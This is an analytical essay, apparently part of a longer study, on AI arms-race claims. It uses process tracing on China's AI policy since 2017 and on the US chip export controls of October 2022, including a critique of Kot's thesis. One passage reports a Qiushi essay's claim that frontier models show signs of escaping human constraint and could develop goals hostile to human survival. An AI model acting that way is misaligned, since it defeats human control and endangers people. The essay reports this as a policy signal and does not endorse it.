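The first release came in 1954, when the government published the transcript of its hearings on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk. Fermi testified that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born", a phrase that Polenberg (2002) uses to introduce Fermi's testimony in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. The hearings also show why documents matter even when witnesses are available. Oppenheimer testified that the committee's opposition had not been unqualified and permanent. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported that a lawyer then read him a sentence from the annex he had signed, which declared that a super bomb should never be produced, and he conceded that it opposed the whole programme.

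Selective release also affected the order in which documents became public. Arneson's paper, which makes the case for going ahead, came out in 1969 because he asked for its declassification. The full report of the scientists who disagreed came out five years later. Until then, readers had the government's reasoning in more detail than the objections to it.

### How far this carries over to AI

The US government owned the materials for the hydrogen bomb and controlled the laboratories, and the programme could not speed up without a decision by the President. Historians therefore had one decision to explain and one government's files to search. Private firms do most of the work on advanced AI, and they can train a more capable model without a president's approval. Explaining why the United States raced would then mean explaining both why the firms pressed ahead and why the government helped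 them or declined to stop them. A researcher could use process tracing to answer the second question fully and still know little about the first.

Company papers are also harder to obtain. No law opens a firm's board minutes after 25 or 30 years. Company records become public through lawsuits, leaks or donations to archives, and a firm may lawfully destroy many of them first. The American half of the table above took 27 years to fill in, even under a declassification system designed to release documents eventually, so the equivalent for an AI company might never be complete.

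Commercial interest deserves a higher starting probability in AI policy than it had in 1950. None of the eight scientists who advised on the hydrogen bomb stood to make a fortune from it, and they felt free to advise against it. Many of the people who best understand frontier AI work for companies that profit from building it. If a researcher initially thought domestic interest three times as likely as each of the other explanations, evidence as strong as the American papers of 1949–50 would still leave the probability of domestic interest at 11 per cent, while evidence of the kind available in 1950 would leave it at 50 per cent.

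The Fermi–Rabi proposal has no close counterpart in AI. It was appealing because no country could be sure its hydrogen bomb worked without a test explosion that other countries could detect. A developer can train and test an AI model inside a data centre without producing any such signal. A government that wanted mutual restraint would have to rely on inspections, intelligence or the other side's word, none of which Acheson trusted in 1950.

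## China's AI plans since 2017 and the claim that Beijing is racing to AGI

Many people in Washington assume that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), much as American officials in 1950 assumed, correctly, that the Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation, and one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete, he reported finding only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages urging the United States to build it.

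Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, note in The Wire China that the common definition of AGI includes both human-level ability and the crucial strategic advantages that the first country to reach it is supposed to gain. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is vaguer and can mean either AGI in this sense or just "general-purpose AI" that handles many kinds of task.

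People who describe a Chinese race often conflate the claim that Beijing wrote its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan in reaction to foreign advances with the claim that Beijing is now trying to reach AGI before the United States does. Either claim could be true without the other, and different kinds of evidence support them.

### Whether AlphaGo caused the 2017 plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national AI plan in July 2017. Its goal was to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. Lovely compares this with a later forecast that the AI market in 2030 will be worth $155 billion in China and $224 billion in the United States. A target of that size suggests ordinary industrial ambition.

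According to a popular story, China's 2017 AI plan came out of a "Sputnik moment", a shock like the one Americans felt when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. In the version the investor Kai-Fu Lee told in *AI Superpowers* (2018), the shock came in May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. The plan appeared less than two months later. Others date the shock to March 2016, when AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol. The New York Times reported in 2017 that two professors who had advised the Chinese government thought Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on the country's politicians.

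If one of these matches caused the plan, serious work on the plan should have started after that match. This is a hoop test, and we can check it because the dates are public.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council's "Internet Plus" guidance includes AI among its eleven priority areas |
| Around the end of 2015 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering starts a study of a national "AI 2.0" strategy under Pan Yunhe |
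| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese agencies issue a three-year AI plan to carry out the Internet Plus guidance |
| August 2016 | The government publishes a list of 15 science megaprojects for 2030, with no separate entry for AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes two reports on AI policy and research |
| February 2017 | The Chinese government adds AI 2.0 to the megaprojects |
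| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen |
| 8 July 2017 | Date on the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council publishes on 20 July |

The Ke Jie version fails the test because six weeks is very little time for a plan that many ministries had to agree on, and the government had made AI a megaproject three months before the match. The Lee Sedol version is more plausible, but AI was already in national policy in 2015, and Pan's study seems to have begun a few months before AlphaGo played Lee. The White House reports came too late to have started the work, but they could have influenced the text.

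Foreign advances probably raised the priority of plans that Chinese scientists and ministries were already preparing. AI had no megaproject of its own in August 2016 but had one by February 2017, after both the Lee match and the American reports. In the plan, the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and noted that the major developed countries were making it a national strategy. The professors' testimony fits this explanation, although advisers who wanted more money for AI had a reason to remember the match as decisive. The United States had also announced its own satellite programme before the real Sputnik, in 1955, two years ahead of the Soviet launch.

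The plan's drafts and the leaders' comments on them have still not been made public, so nobody can say how much smaller or later the plan would have been without AlphaGo. The plan's effect abroad is easier to trace. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that American fears of losing an AI race began when the plan was published.

### What a state race to AGI should leave behind

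A government racing to AGI would expect it within years, want to reach it before its rival, and move resources accordingly. Outsiders can't observe what China's leaders expect or want, but they can look for shifts in resources and for instructions to the officials who would have to carry them out.

Transformer calls centralised computing power a necessary condition for a serious state-led AGI effort and reports no concerted move towards it in China. American firms train their leading models on clusters of 100,000 chips or more. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic from early 2025, the sceptic says that China added an estimated one million AI chips or more in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but that their owners scattered them across small sites and left many underused. The industry ministry put AGI in the same programme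 as the metaverse, and when it funded AGI projects, it wanted data centres with 1,024 processors.

The picture had changed somewhat by the summer of 2026. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported that a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in a national computing network between 2026 and 2030. He said that the country's AI computing capacity was 2.8 times what it had been a year earlier, and that the state would coordinate where the network was built so that localities did not all rush in at once. Coordinating the sites of a network that many users will share is central planning of computing power, but it is not a sign of a crash programme, as giving one laboratory enough chips for a giant training run would be.

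The compute test also proves less than its users suggest. If the absence of a central cluster showed that China was not racing, it would show the same about the United States, where Washington has not pooled the country's chips because private firms own most of them. The absence does count against a Chinese Manhattan Project, the form of racing that Helberg's commission wanted the United States to match.

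Official plans also offer little evidence of a race to AGI. The AI Plus initiative, China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its headline targets are for adoption, including the use of new AI devices and agents across 90 per cent of the relevant markets by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this commitment has no deadline or budget. By contrast, the same plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, especially in semiconductors. In July the planning agency's AI priorities were basic theory, training, efficient inference, models that handle several kinds of data, agents and applications, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*.

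Spending is the weakest of these tests. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone had spent about $80 billion in 2025 and four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Even the 4 trillion yuan for the computing network, about $560 billion over five years, is less than those four companies planned to spend in 2026. But Chinese firms have less capital, and export controls limit the chips they can buy. A government that badly wanted AGI and couldn't afford it would also spend less than its rival. The scattering of China's chips is better evidence against a race than the low total, because Beijing could have brought together the chips it had.

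Beijing's support for open models is even harder to reconcile with a race for decisive advantage. Xi Jinping praised open source at the World AI Conference in July 2026, days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, a powerful model whose weights it planned to publish. The panel in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* took this to mean that Beijing sees AI as a normal technology, to be spread cheaply and exported like any other product. A state that expected the first AGI to settle the balance of power would be giving up a lot by supporting open models. Alternatively, China may be giving its models away because it is behind and wants to win users and developers, in which case it would stop when it catches up. The panellists thought Beijing might change its mind once a Chinese model became dangerous enough.

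### The "dangerous fiction" and the case against it

Ó hÉigeartaigh has made the fullest argument that the race is not real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

His argument begins with the word "race", which implies at least two competitors who are trying to win, as a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts it. In The Wire China, he and Loke argue that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think today's methods are promising but probably insufficient. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they would want it. They want AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. On this view,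 the actual race to AGI is between American companies, some of which use the Chinese threat to argue against regulation. He calls the claim that Beijing is racing dangerous because it could become true. If Washington acts as though Beijing is racing, Beijing may conclude that it has to.

The evidence about Chinese policy is stronger than the evidence about American motives. Profit explains why a company repeats its warnings about China, but the warnings could still be correct. Transformer's article rests largely on a forthcoming paper co-authored by Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it doesn't independently confirm what he and Loke wrote. Chan reached a similar view, telling Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology rather than to achieve AGI. ChinaTalk also judged that the sceptic had won the debate, but warned that its judgement reflected only the situation at the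 time.

There is some good evidence for the claim that Beijing is racing to AGI. In April 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party, called for the development of 通用人工智能 and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong followed with local AGI initiatives. Sceptics reply that a People's Daily article soon explained the term by contrasting AI that does one job with AI that does several, and said the second kind was in its early stages. The local plans mostly concern health care, city management and self-driving cars. This is a fair reply for 2023, but it relies on the party's newspaper to explain what the party's leaders meant.

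Nobody disputes that some Chinese companies want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said, "Our destination is AGI." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's ultimate goal when it announced its $53 billion plan. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, brought several leading open-source laboratories together in 2026 for an event called AGI-Next, described in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Zhipu is the hardest case for Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. It focuses on state customers and took money from several state-led funds in March 2025. The Chinese state therefore pays for AGI research, though the amounts would be small for an American laboratory, and a local fund that backs Zhipu may only want a return.

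People close to the leadership also use the language of rivalry. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Two months later, at a Politburo study session on AI, Xi called for concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software. Specialists disagreed in DigiChina's *Forum* about what the session meant. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society inferred that the leaders saw falling behind as an existential threat and summed up their mood as "game on for AI supremacy". Loke took the same report as confirmation that Beijing thinks it can win through adoption. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought officials would tacitly welcome whatever ended up being called AGI if it was useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

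Triolo and Loke may both be right, because China can compete with the United States in AI without racing to AGI. Chan calls China's drive to make its own chips "Manhattan Project-like" and says that American controls sped it up. In chipmaking, the state has stated a goal, directs the work centrally and is reacting to its rival. Chips would also be essential to any later attempt at AGI, so the drive is compatible with the racing claim, but it is equally compatible with wanting a chip industry that Washington can't shut down.

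### Fear of losing control

In November 2026, 青原 (2026) wrote in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraint. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people intended, and might even threaten human survival. Its publication made it harder to say, as one could until recently, that China's leaders gave little sign of believing in the kind of AI that American laboratories talk about.

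The passage counts against one step in Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, that Beijing does not take such systems seriously, and supports another, that Beijing is interested in cooperating on the risks. But it is a single sentence in a long essay that gives more space to the needs of developing countries. The essay quotes Xi several times but does not attribute this sentence to him. Eleven days later the journal's website repeated the passage in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract from the essay that adds no independent evidence.

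The essay's recommendations are modest compared with the dangers it describes, and it does not propose a joint halt or a limit on frontier training. It accuses "individual countries" of using export controls and exclusive clubs to split the AI industry, and says that falling trust between the great powers has made it hard to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. It suggests starting with climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. A government in the assurance model might well reason this way, but so might one that only wanted to blame Washington, so the essay does not help distinguish between them.

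The planning agency's statements that month were more practical. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November its officials promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law, which China still lacked. They also announced safety standards covering development through deployment, but gave no timetable. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an aggregator's digest of press reports, connects these standards with fears that AI could escape human control, but that description came from others, not the officials. The State Council had been working on an AI law since 2023, so a promise to speed it up is only modest evidence of new alarm.

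Chinese officials can voice concern about control and rivalry together. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a system to prevent AI risks as the technology became a key area of global competition, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In the laboratory race described earlier, deadlock changed to racing and then to assurance as the expected danger rose. If China's leaders come to believe that AGI is near, their preferences might move towards assurance because they fear losing control of it, or towards racing because they fear that America will have it first. The public record doesn't show which fear would be stronger.

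### Tracing a policy backwards

Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has developed a way to study Chinese AI policy without access to top leaders. He starts from a finished rule and traces its ideas back in time. He first looks at the rule's wording and the earlier official texts that share it. Then he looks at which agencies signed the rule and what each of them usually wants, and at the scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies who were discussing the idea before officials took it up. Finally, he identifies the event that started the discussion. He also accounts for party ideology and Xi's priorities, which decide which ideas can become policy.

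China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, deal mostly with how apps choose the news and videos people see. Sheehan traces that concern to 2017, when party newspapers attacked the news app Toutiao for letting an algorithm decide what people read. One article in the rules instead makes platforms protect the pay, hours and rest of workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns. That article's origins go back to September 2020, when the magazine Renwu published an investigation of food couriers who broke traffic laws to meet delivery times set by an algorithm. The investigation drew on academic research and caused a public outcry. Agencies issued guidance on couriers' rights in July 2021, and the following month the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, published the draft rules.

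This is process tracing with the last step missing. It identifies where an idea came from, who carried it into the bureaucracy and which proposed causes came too late to explain the outcome. Every step Sheehan found for the algorithm rules is domestic, so explaining them by competition with the United States would require finding a step that Sheehan missed. The method can't recover arguments that lost, because an official who objected to the couriers' article, or a Politburo member who wanted a much larger AGI programme, would leave no trace in the published text. It also works best for regulation, because agencies publish drafts and invite comment, which doesn't happen with secret weapons projects.

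The same approach can be tried on the warnings about control. In April 2025 Xi called for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" systems. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, noted in DigiChina that guidelines from 2021 and an emergency plan from February 2025 already referred to similar mechanisms. Nearly the same list appears in both Xi's speech of July 2026 and 青原's essay, so it has clear precedents in policy and Xi's authority behind it. The sentence about human survival has no such precedent in these speeches. A researcher who wants to know whether Beijing's position has changed could watch for that sentence under Xi's name or in an agency's instructions.

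### What silence about AGI is worth

Sceptics rely heavily on the fact that Chinese plans hardly mention AGI. This is good evidence against a race only if a racing government would probably have mentioned AGI, and there are reasons on both sides. Thousands of local officials and state banks look to these plans to know what to support, so a national mobilisation would be difficult to run without naming its goal. The State Council also announced its AI ambitions publicly in 2017. But Beijing's industrial plan Made in China 2025 alarmed Washington, and by 2019 leaders had largely stopped mentioning it in public while they went on supporting the industries it covered. China has also kept a major national project secret before, when it built its first atomic bomb.

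Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives another reason in DigiChina not to infer much about what the Politburo discussed from the lack of any mention of AGI in the official report of its April 2025 study session. The report also did not mention large language models, generative AI or agents, even though the Chinese government had been regulating generative AI since 2023.

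Some invented numbers show how much missing evidence could matter. Suppose a government with a crash programme to build AGI would publicly name AGI as a national target with probability 0.40, and a government without one would do so with probability 0.10. Not finding a target then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 to 0.90, or 0.67, which would lower even odds to a probability of 40 per cent. Not finding a giant data centre should count for more, because a data centre needs chips, power and builders and is harder to hide than a policy goal. If 90 per cent of crash programmes and 10 per cent of other governments would build one, and outsiders would notice it 70 per cent of the time, the ratio for not finding one is 0.40. Together, the two absences lower the probability of a crash programme to 21 per cent.

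That figure favours the sceptic because it treats the two absences of evidence as independent. A government careful enough to keep AGI out of its plans would also try to hide the cluster. If outsiders would notice it only one time in ten, the combined probability is 38 per cent, and neither absence helps the sceptic much. The case against a Chinese crash programme therefore depends mainly on how well outside intelligence can count China's chips and data centres, and less on official documents.

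This evidence doesn't count against the weaker claim that Beijing would like to have AGI if it turned out to be possible, which is probably true of most governments that have thought about it. On the test sheet, Chinese policy clearly takes American progress into account, most of all on chips. The record contains no comparison of mutual restraint with racing, and no document about what Beijing would do if it learned that Washington had stopped or held back.

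Some future events would give clearer evidence of whether Beijing is racing to AGI. In a scenario Irene Zhang wrote for ChinaTalk, the state takes over a laboratory with an exceptional model, keeps the full version for itself and lets the company release only a weakened one. Zhang defended this as a real possibility, while three colleagues each gave it a 15 per cent chance. If it happened, or if officials began moving other companies' chips to a single laboratory, the belief that Beijing treats AI as a normal technology would fail a test it has passed so far.

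## The US chip export controls of October 2022

China's drive to make its own AI chips is partly a response to American export controls, the most important of which date from 7 October 2022. On that day the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports with both civilian and military uses, cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The bureau said it wanted to keep the technology from the Chinese military. Others have attributed the controls to a race for AGI, a wish to keep China behind for good, or a wish to protect American industry.

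### From screening buyers to restricting a country

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule required exporters to get a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them, to anyone in China, and the bureau would consider most applications with a "presumption of denial". Exporters also needed a licence for many items destined for a Chinese supercomputer.

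Other parts of the rule covered factories in China that made logic chips, which do calculations, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. They also covered factories making advanced DRAM chips, which hold data while a computer works on it, and advanced NAND flash chips, which store data. According to the bureau's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), licence applications for Chinese-owned plants would face a presumption of denial, while the bureau would decide case by case on plants in China owned by multinationals. American individuals and companies also needed a licence to help such plants make advanced chips, even if the goods involved were foreign.

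Until then, American policy had depended mainly on who was buying. Kot (2025) recounts in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, that under a 2007 rule officials were to approve exports to China for civilian use and generally deny those that would directly and significantly help its armed forces. The department also kept an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters needed a licence to supply with specified goods. In 2020 about $22.6 billion of American exports to China involved technology subject to controls, and 98 per cent of that trade went ahead without a licence. Under the 2022 rule, applications to export the most powerful AI chips to China faced a presumption of denial whether the buyer was a hospital or a weapons laboratory.

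The bureau issued a separate rule on inspections the same day. If a foreign government stopped American officials from checking how a company used American goods, the bureau would put the company on an "Unverified List" after 60 days and could start moving it to the Entity List after 60 more. The bureau also added 31 organisations to the Unverified List and removed nine that had met its requirements. A Chinese company could therefore improve its position if Beijing allowed the inspections, but the chip rule offered no comparable way to have its restrictions lifted.

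### How officials reached the decision

In 2021, according to Transformer, a national commission on AI chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission and had earlier researched threats to human survival at Oxford, then took a senior post in the White House science office. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan also became White House advisers on technology. All three had worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. While there, Buchanan wrote a 2020 paper that described computing power as one of the three basic inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms.

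Alan Estevez took charge of the bureau in the spring of 2022. In WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, Estevez recalls that Chhabra and Matheny approached him over breakfast soon afterwards. He told WIRED that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting economic growth, wanted a more tailored list. Several former officials said that Chhabra's bureaucratic skill and determination were central to making the policy happen. Matheny left that summer, before the rule came out, to run the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

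The government began by writing to individual companies, telling the AI chip designers Nvidia and AMD that they now needed a licence to sell their most powerful chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the first disclosure of these restrictions to 1 September.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the policy its best-known rationale two weeks later. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He added that that year's sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could be more than a preventive tool and could also impose costs on adversaries and, over time, weaken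 them on the battlefield.

Sullivan's remark about the lead is weaker evidence of a drive for dominance than many people think, because racing alone ranks above racing together in the racing, assurance and deadlock models. Any government that had decided to compete would therefore want a large lead. Sullivan did not say whether Washington would accept a smaller one if China also accepted limits. The change of policy is a little more informative, since a government that had always wanted to dominate would have had no reason to settle for a two-generation lead for decades. Sullivan attributed the change to a new "strategic environment", which suggests that officials were reacting to something. The speech also came after the letters to Nvidia and AMD, so it shows how officials explained a policy they had already begun, but little about how they chose it.

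On 30 September Chhabra answered questions in public, in a conversation that Brookings' *Global China* (2022) transcribes. He said that a public rule usually followed letters like these. He explained that the restrictions covered chips that combined computing power with fast connections to other chips, and that the government was worried about what some countries might do with them in modelling, large language models and weapons development. He added that it made no sense to restrict a technology if a foreign firm would take over the American firm's sales. He also warned against treating industry as a bloc, because some companies, which he did not name, had strongly supported export controls.

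The bureau published the rule a week later without first inviting comments, citing an urgent need to counter China's actions, and took comments for two months afterwards. As a result, researchers can't compare a public draft with the final text, as they normally would to find out whose requests officials had granted.

In May 2023, The Japan Times (2023) reported that Biden had presented the controls partly as a chance for American industry to become competitive again, but that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had "a second agenda: arms control". If the Chinese military could not get the chips, it might be slower to build AI weapons, and governments would have time to work out rules for them. This is the closest the public record comes to showing that anyone had mutual limits in mind. But the method was still to deny China the means to compete, and there is no sign that anyone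 asked Beijing what limits it would accept.

### Kot's explanation

Kot's thesis already applies process tracing to the controls. It starts from Jervis's security dilemma and adds that, with technologies such as chips, a government may be unable to tell whether a rival's civilian industry is also equipping its armed forces. Kot calls the ease of telling civilian from military uses "distinguishability". When it is low, a fearful government will tend to treat civilian technology as military.

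Earlier writers had treated distinguishability mainly as a property of the technology. Kot argues that it also depends on the country, mainly on how closely its civilian and military industries are connected and how far its companies have to serve the state. This would explain why Washington worries less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's rise. The thesis's two hypotheses are that American controls will be tighter the more Americans perceive China's civilian and military sectors as integrated (H1) and the more they perceive Chinese business as subordinate to the state (H2).

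Kot relies mostly on English-language sources for the Chinese side because the argument is about American perceptions. These sources include guides from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, which studies China for the Pentagon, and the work of the economists Barry Naughton and Nicholas Lardy. For the American side, Kot uses export regulations, the Entity List and Hugo Meijer's book *Trading with the Enemy* (2016), which draws on interviews with officials.

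The history runs from 1949 to 2025. Under Mao, Washington saw no private economy in China to distinguish from the state, and embargoed everything. In the 1980s it sold China dual-use technology and some military equipment, because both countries opposed the Soviet Union. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989 the United States banned arms sales, but American companies still wanted the Chinese market, so officials began to separate civilian buyers from military ones. From 1996, for instance, the most powerful computer that could be imported without a licence was three and a half times as powerful for civilian buyers in China as for the military. Market reforms in China made such distinctions seem workable. Then Xi Jinping promoted "military-civil fusion", a strategy for bringing civilian technology into the armed forces, and tightened the party's control over business. In Kot's account, Washington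 responded by adding more and more Chinese companies to its restricted lists, found that this was not enough, and turned to restrictions on the whole country.

Kot's main quantitative evidence comes from the Entity List. Kot collected the official reason for each listing from the Federal Register and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to sort the reasons into categories twice, with a different prompt each time. Kot then checked by hand the cases where the classification was uncertain or the two results differed. The totals and the final row are sums of Kot's figures.

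| Reason for listing a Chinese entity | May 2019 | March 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military end use in China | 132 | 712 | 580 |
| Diversion of goods to Russia | 2 | 132 | 130 |
| Other diversion | 48 | 139 | 91 |
| Human rights | 0 | 76 | 76 |
| Total | 182 | 1,059 | 877 |

Military end use accounts for 66 per cent of the additions. Kot concludes that both hypotheses are largely supported.

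### How well the evidence supports it

Military end use already accounted for 73 per cent of Chinese listings in May 2019 and had slipped to 67 per cent by March 2025, so the 66 per cent figure does not show a turn towards military concerns. Washington was listing far more Chinese organisations for every reason, which could simply mean that relations had got worse. The count also includes listings from after October 2022, which cannot have caused the rule.

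A more basic difficulty is that officials can list a company for helping the Chinese military only if they have identified it as doing so, or believe they have. Hundreds of new listings could therefore mean that officials were getting better at telling military suppliers from other firms. Kot reads them as a sign that military links had become so common that officials stopped trusting the distinction. The numbers fit either reading. The 175 listings that mention military-civil fusion by name are better evidence for Kot's reading.

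The thesis also treats tighter export controls both as a result of growing fear and as proof of it. Kot sets out to explain how threatening American officials found China's technology, and measures this by how restrictive their export controls were. If officials had tightened the controls as a favour to an American chip company, the measure would still count that as fear. A separate measure, such as intelligence assessments written before the rule, would avoid the problem, but most such assessments are secret.

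Official reasons need the same caution. The law that the bureau relied on allows export controls for national security and foreign policy, so officials would have given such reasons whatever their motives. Kot assigns no probabilities to this evidence, though the text of the rule supports the thesis better than Kot realised. Kot notes that the October 2023 update explicitly cited military-civil fusion, but the original rule had already done so. The bureau wrote in the original rule that fusion made it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses, and that this weakened the existing controls. This is almost exactly Kot's mechanism, but the bureau was justifying the limits on Americans helping Chinese chip factories, not the ban on selling AI chips.

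Suppose officials would write such a passage with probability 0.9 if they had lost the ability to tell buyers apart, and 0.6 if they only wanted a respectable reason to hold China back. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise the probability of the first explanation from 50 to 60 per cent.

The same rule contains an argument that does not depend on telling buyers apart. The bureau wrote that China's ability to make advanced chips at home would itself be contrary to American security interests. Rasser and Wolf (2022), who praised the policy's scope and timing in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, wrote that the government believed such a capability in China was a risk regardless of the user or the use. Kot quotes this as support for the distinguishability explanation. But if officials believed it, distinguishability had little to do with their decision, because perfect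 information about every Chinese buyer would not have changed it.

The treatment of factories gives some support to Kot's claim that Washington distrusts firms it thinks Beijing can command. The bureau was willing to consider applications from multinationals' plants in China on their merits, taking account of their customers and compliance plans, but it reviewed those from Chinese-owned plants with a presumption of denial. The difference in treatment would also fit a wish to avoid a quarrel with South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies own some of the multinational plants.

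Kot acknowledges that the thesis studies a single case, looks only at American perceptions and does not claim to have found the sole cause. Kot also considers whether hostility is the real cause, leading officials both to tighten controls and to stop believing that buyers were civilian. The best test would compare two periods of equal hostility in which distinguishability differed, but Kot doubts that such periods exist. The thesis's own history lends weight to the objection, because changes in hostility seem to have come first in two earlier periods. After China entered the Korean War, American officials assumed that all trade would help the Chinese army. In the 1980s, they stopped caring about the difference between civilian and military buyers because the two countries had a common enemy.

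Kot answers that the two shape each other. Hostility makes officials look for military links, and the links they find make China seem more dangerous. This is plausible, but it makes the hypotheses hard to refute, since any tightening of the controls could count in favour of both.

### The Xiaomi case

Disputed listings show how little outsiders can check. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it considers part of China's military-industrial base. Xiaomi, which makes smartphones, and Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, both sued to be removed from it. Kot writes that the Pentagon chose to remove them without a court ruling, and that some analysts thought it did so to avoid disclosing classified intelligence in court.

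If those analysts are right, a company's removal is little evidence of whether it had military ties. In Xiaomi's case, though, a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation in March 2021 after finding that the company was likely to win, and the Pentagon dropped it two months later. Weak evidence therefore explains Xiaomi's removal at least as well as secret evidence does, particularly since American judges can often read classified evidence in private. The secrecy explanation is no stronger for Hesai, because the Pentagon put the company back on the list in October 2024.

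Kot's thesis is about what officials believed, so it may not matter whether Xiaomi really served the Chinese military. But if the Pentagon could list a large public company on evidence that did not persuade a judge, a count of listings partly measures how readily officials make accusations.

### Military use, AGI, dominance or protection

The table shows how well the main evidence fits each of the four explanations. "Expected" means that the evidence is roughly what one would predict if the explanation were true.

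| Evidence | Military use | Race to AGI | Lasting dominance | Economic protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials cited weapons and surveillance | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Washington acted over Chinese nuclear supercomputing in 2015 | Expected | No bearing | No bearing | No bearing |
| The rule targets chips that work well in large clusters | Expected | Expected | Expected | No bearing |
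| The rule limits production of storage memory | Possible | Surprising | Expected | Expected |
| The White House wanted more restrictions than Commerce did | Expected | Expected | Expected | Surprising |
| The controls caught Nvidia off guard and cost it sales | Possible | Possible | Possible | Surprising |
| Officials hoped to buy time for rules on AI weapons | Expected | Possible | Surprising | Surprising |

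Fear of military use has the longest documentary record of the explanations. In February 2015, more than seven years before the chip rule and before anyone was worrying about large language models, the bureau listed four Chinese organisations because it believed their supercomputers were helping to develop nuclear weapons. In 2022 it again cited nuclear weapons design, along with an intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The explanation therefore clearly passes the test of whether the rival's progress came before the decision. It accounts less well for the breadth of the rule. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links, though Kot would reply that Washington could not be sure of that.

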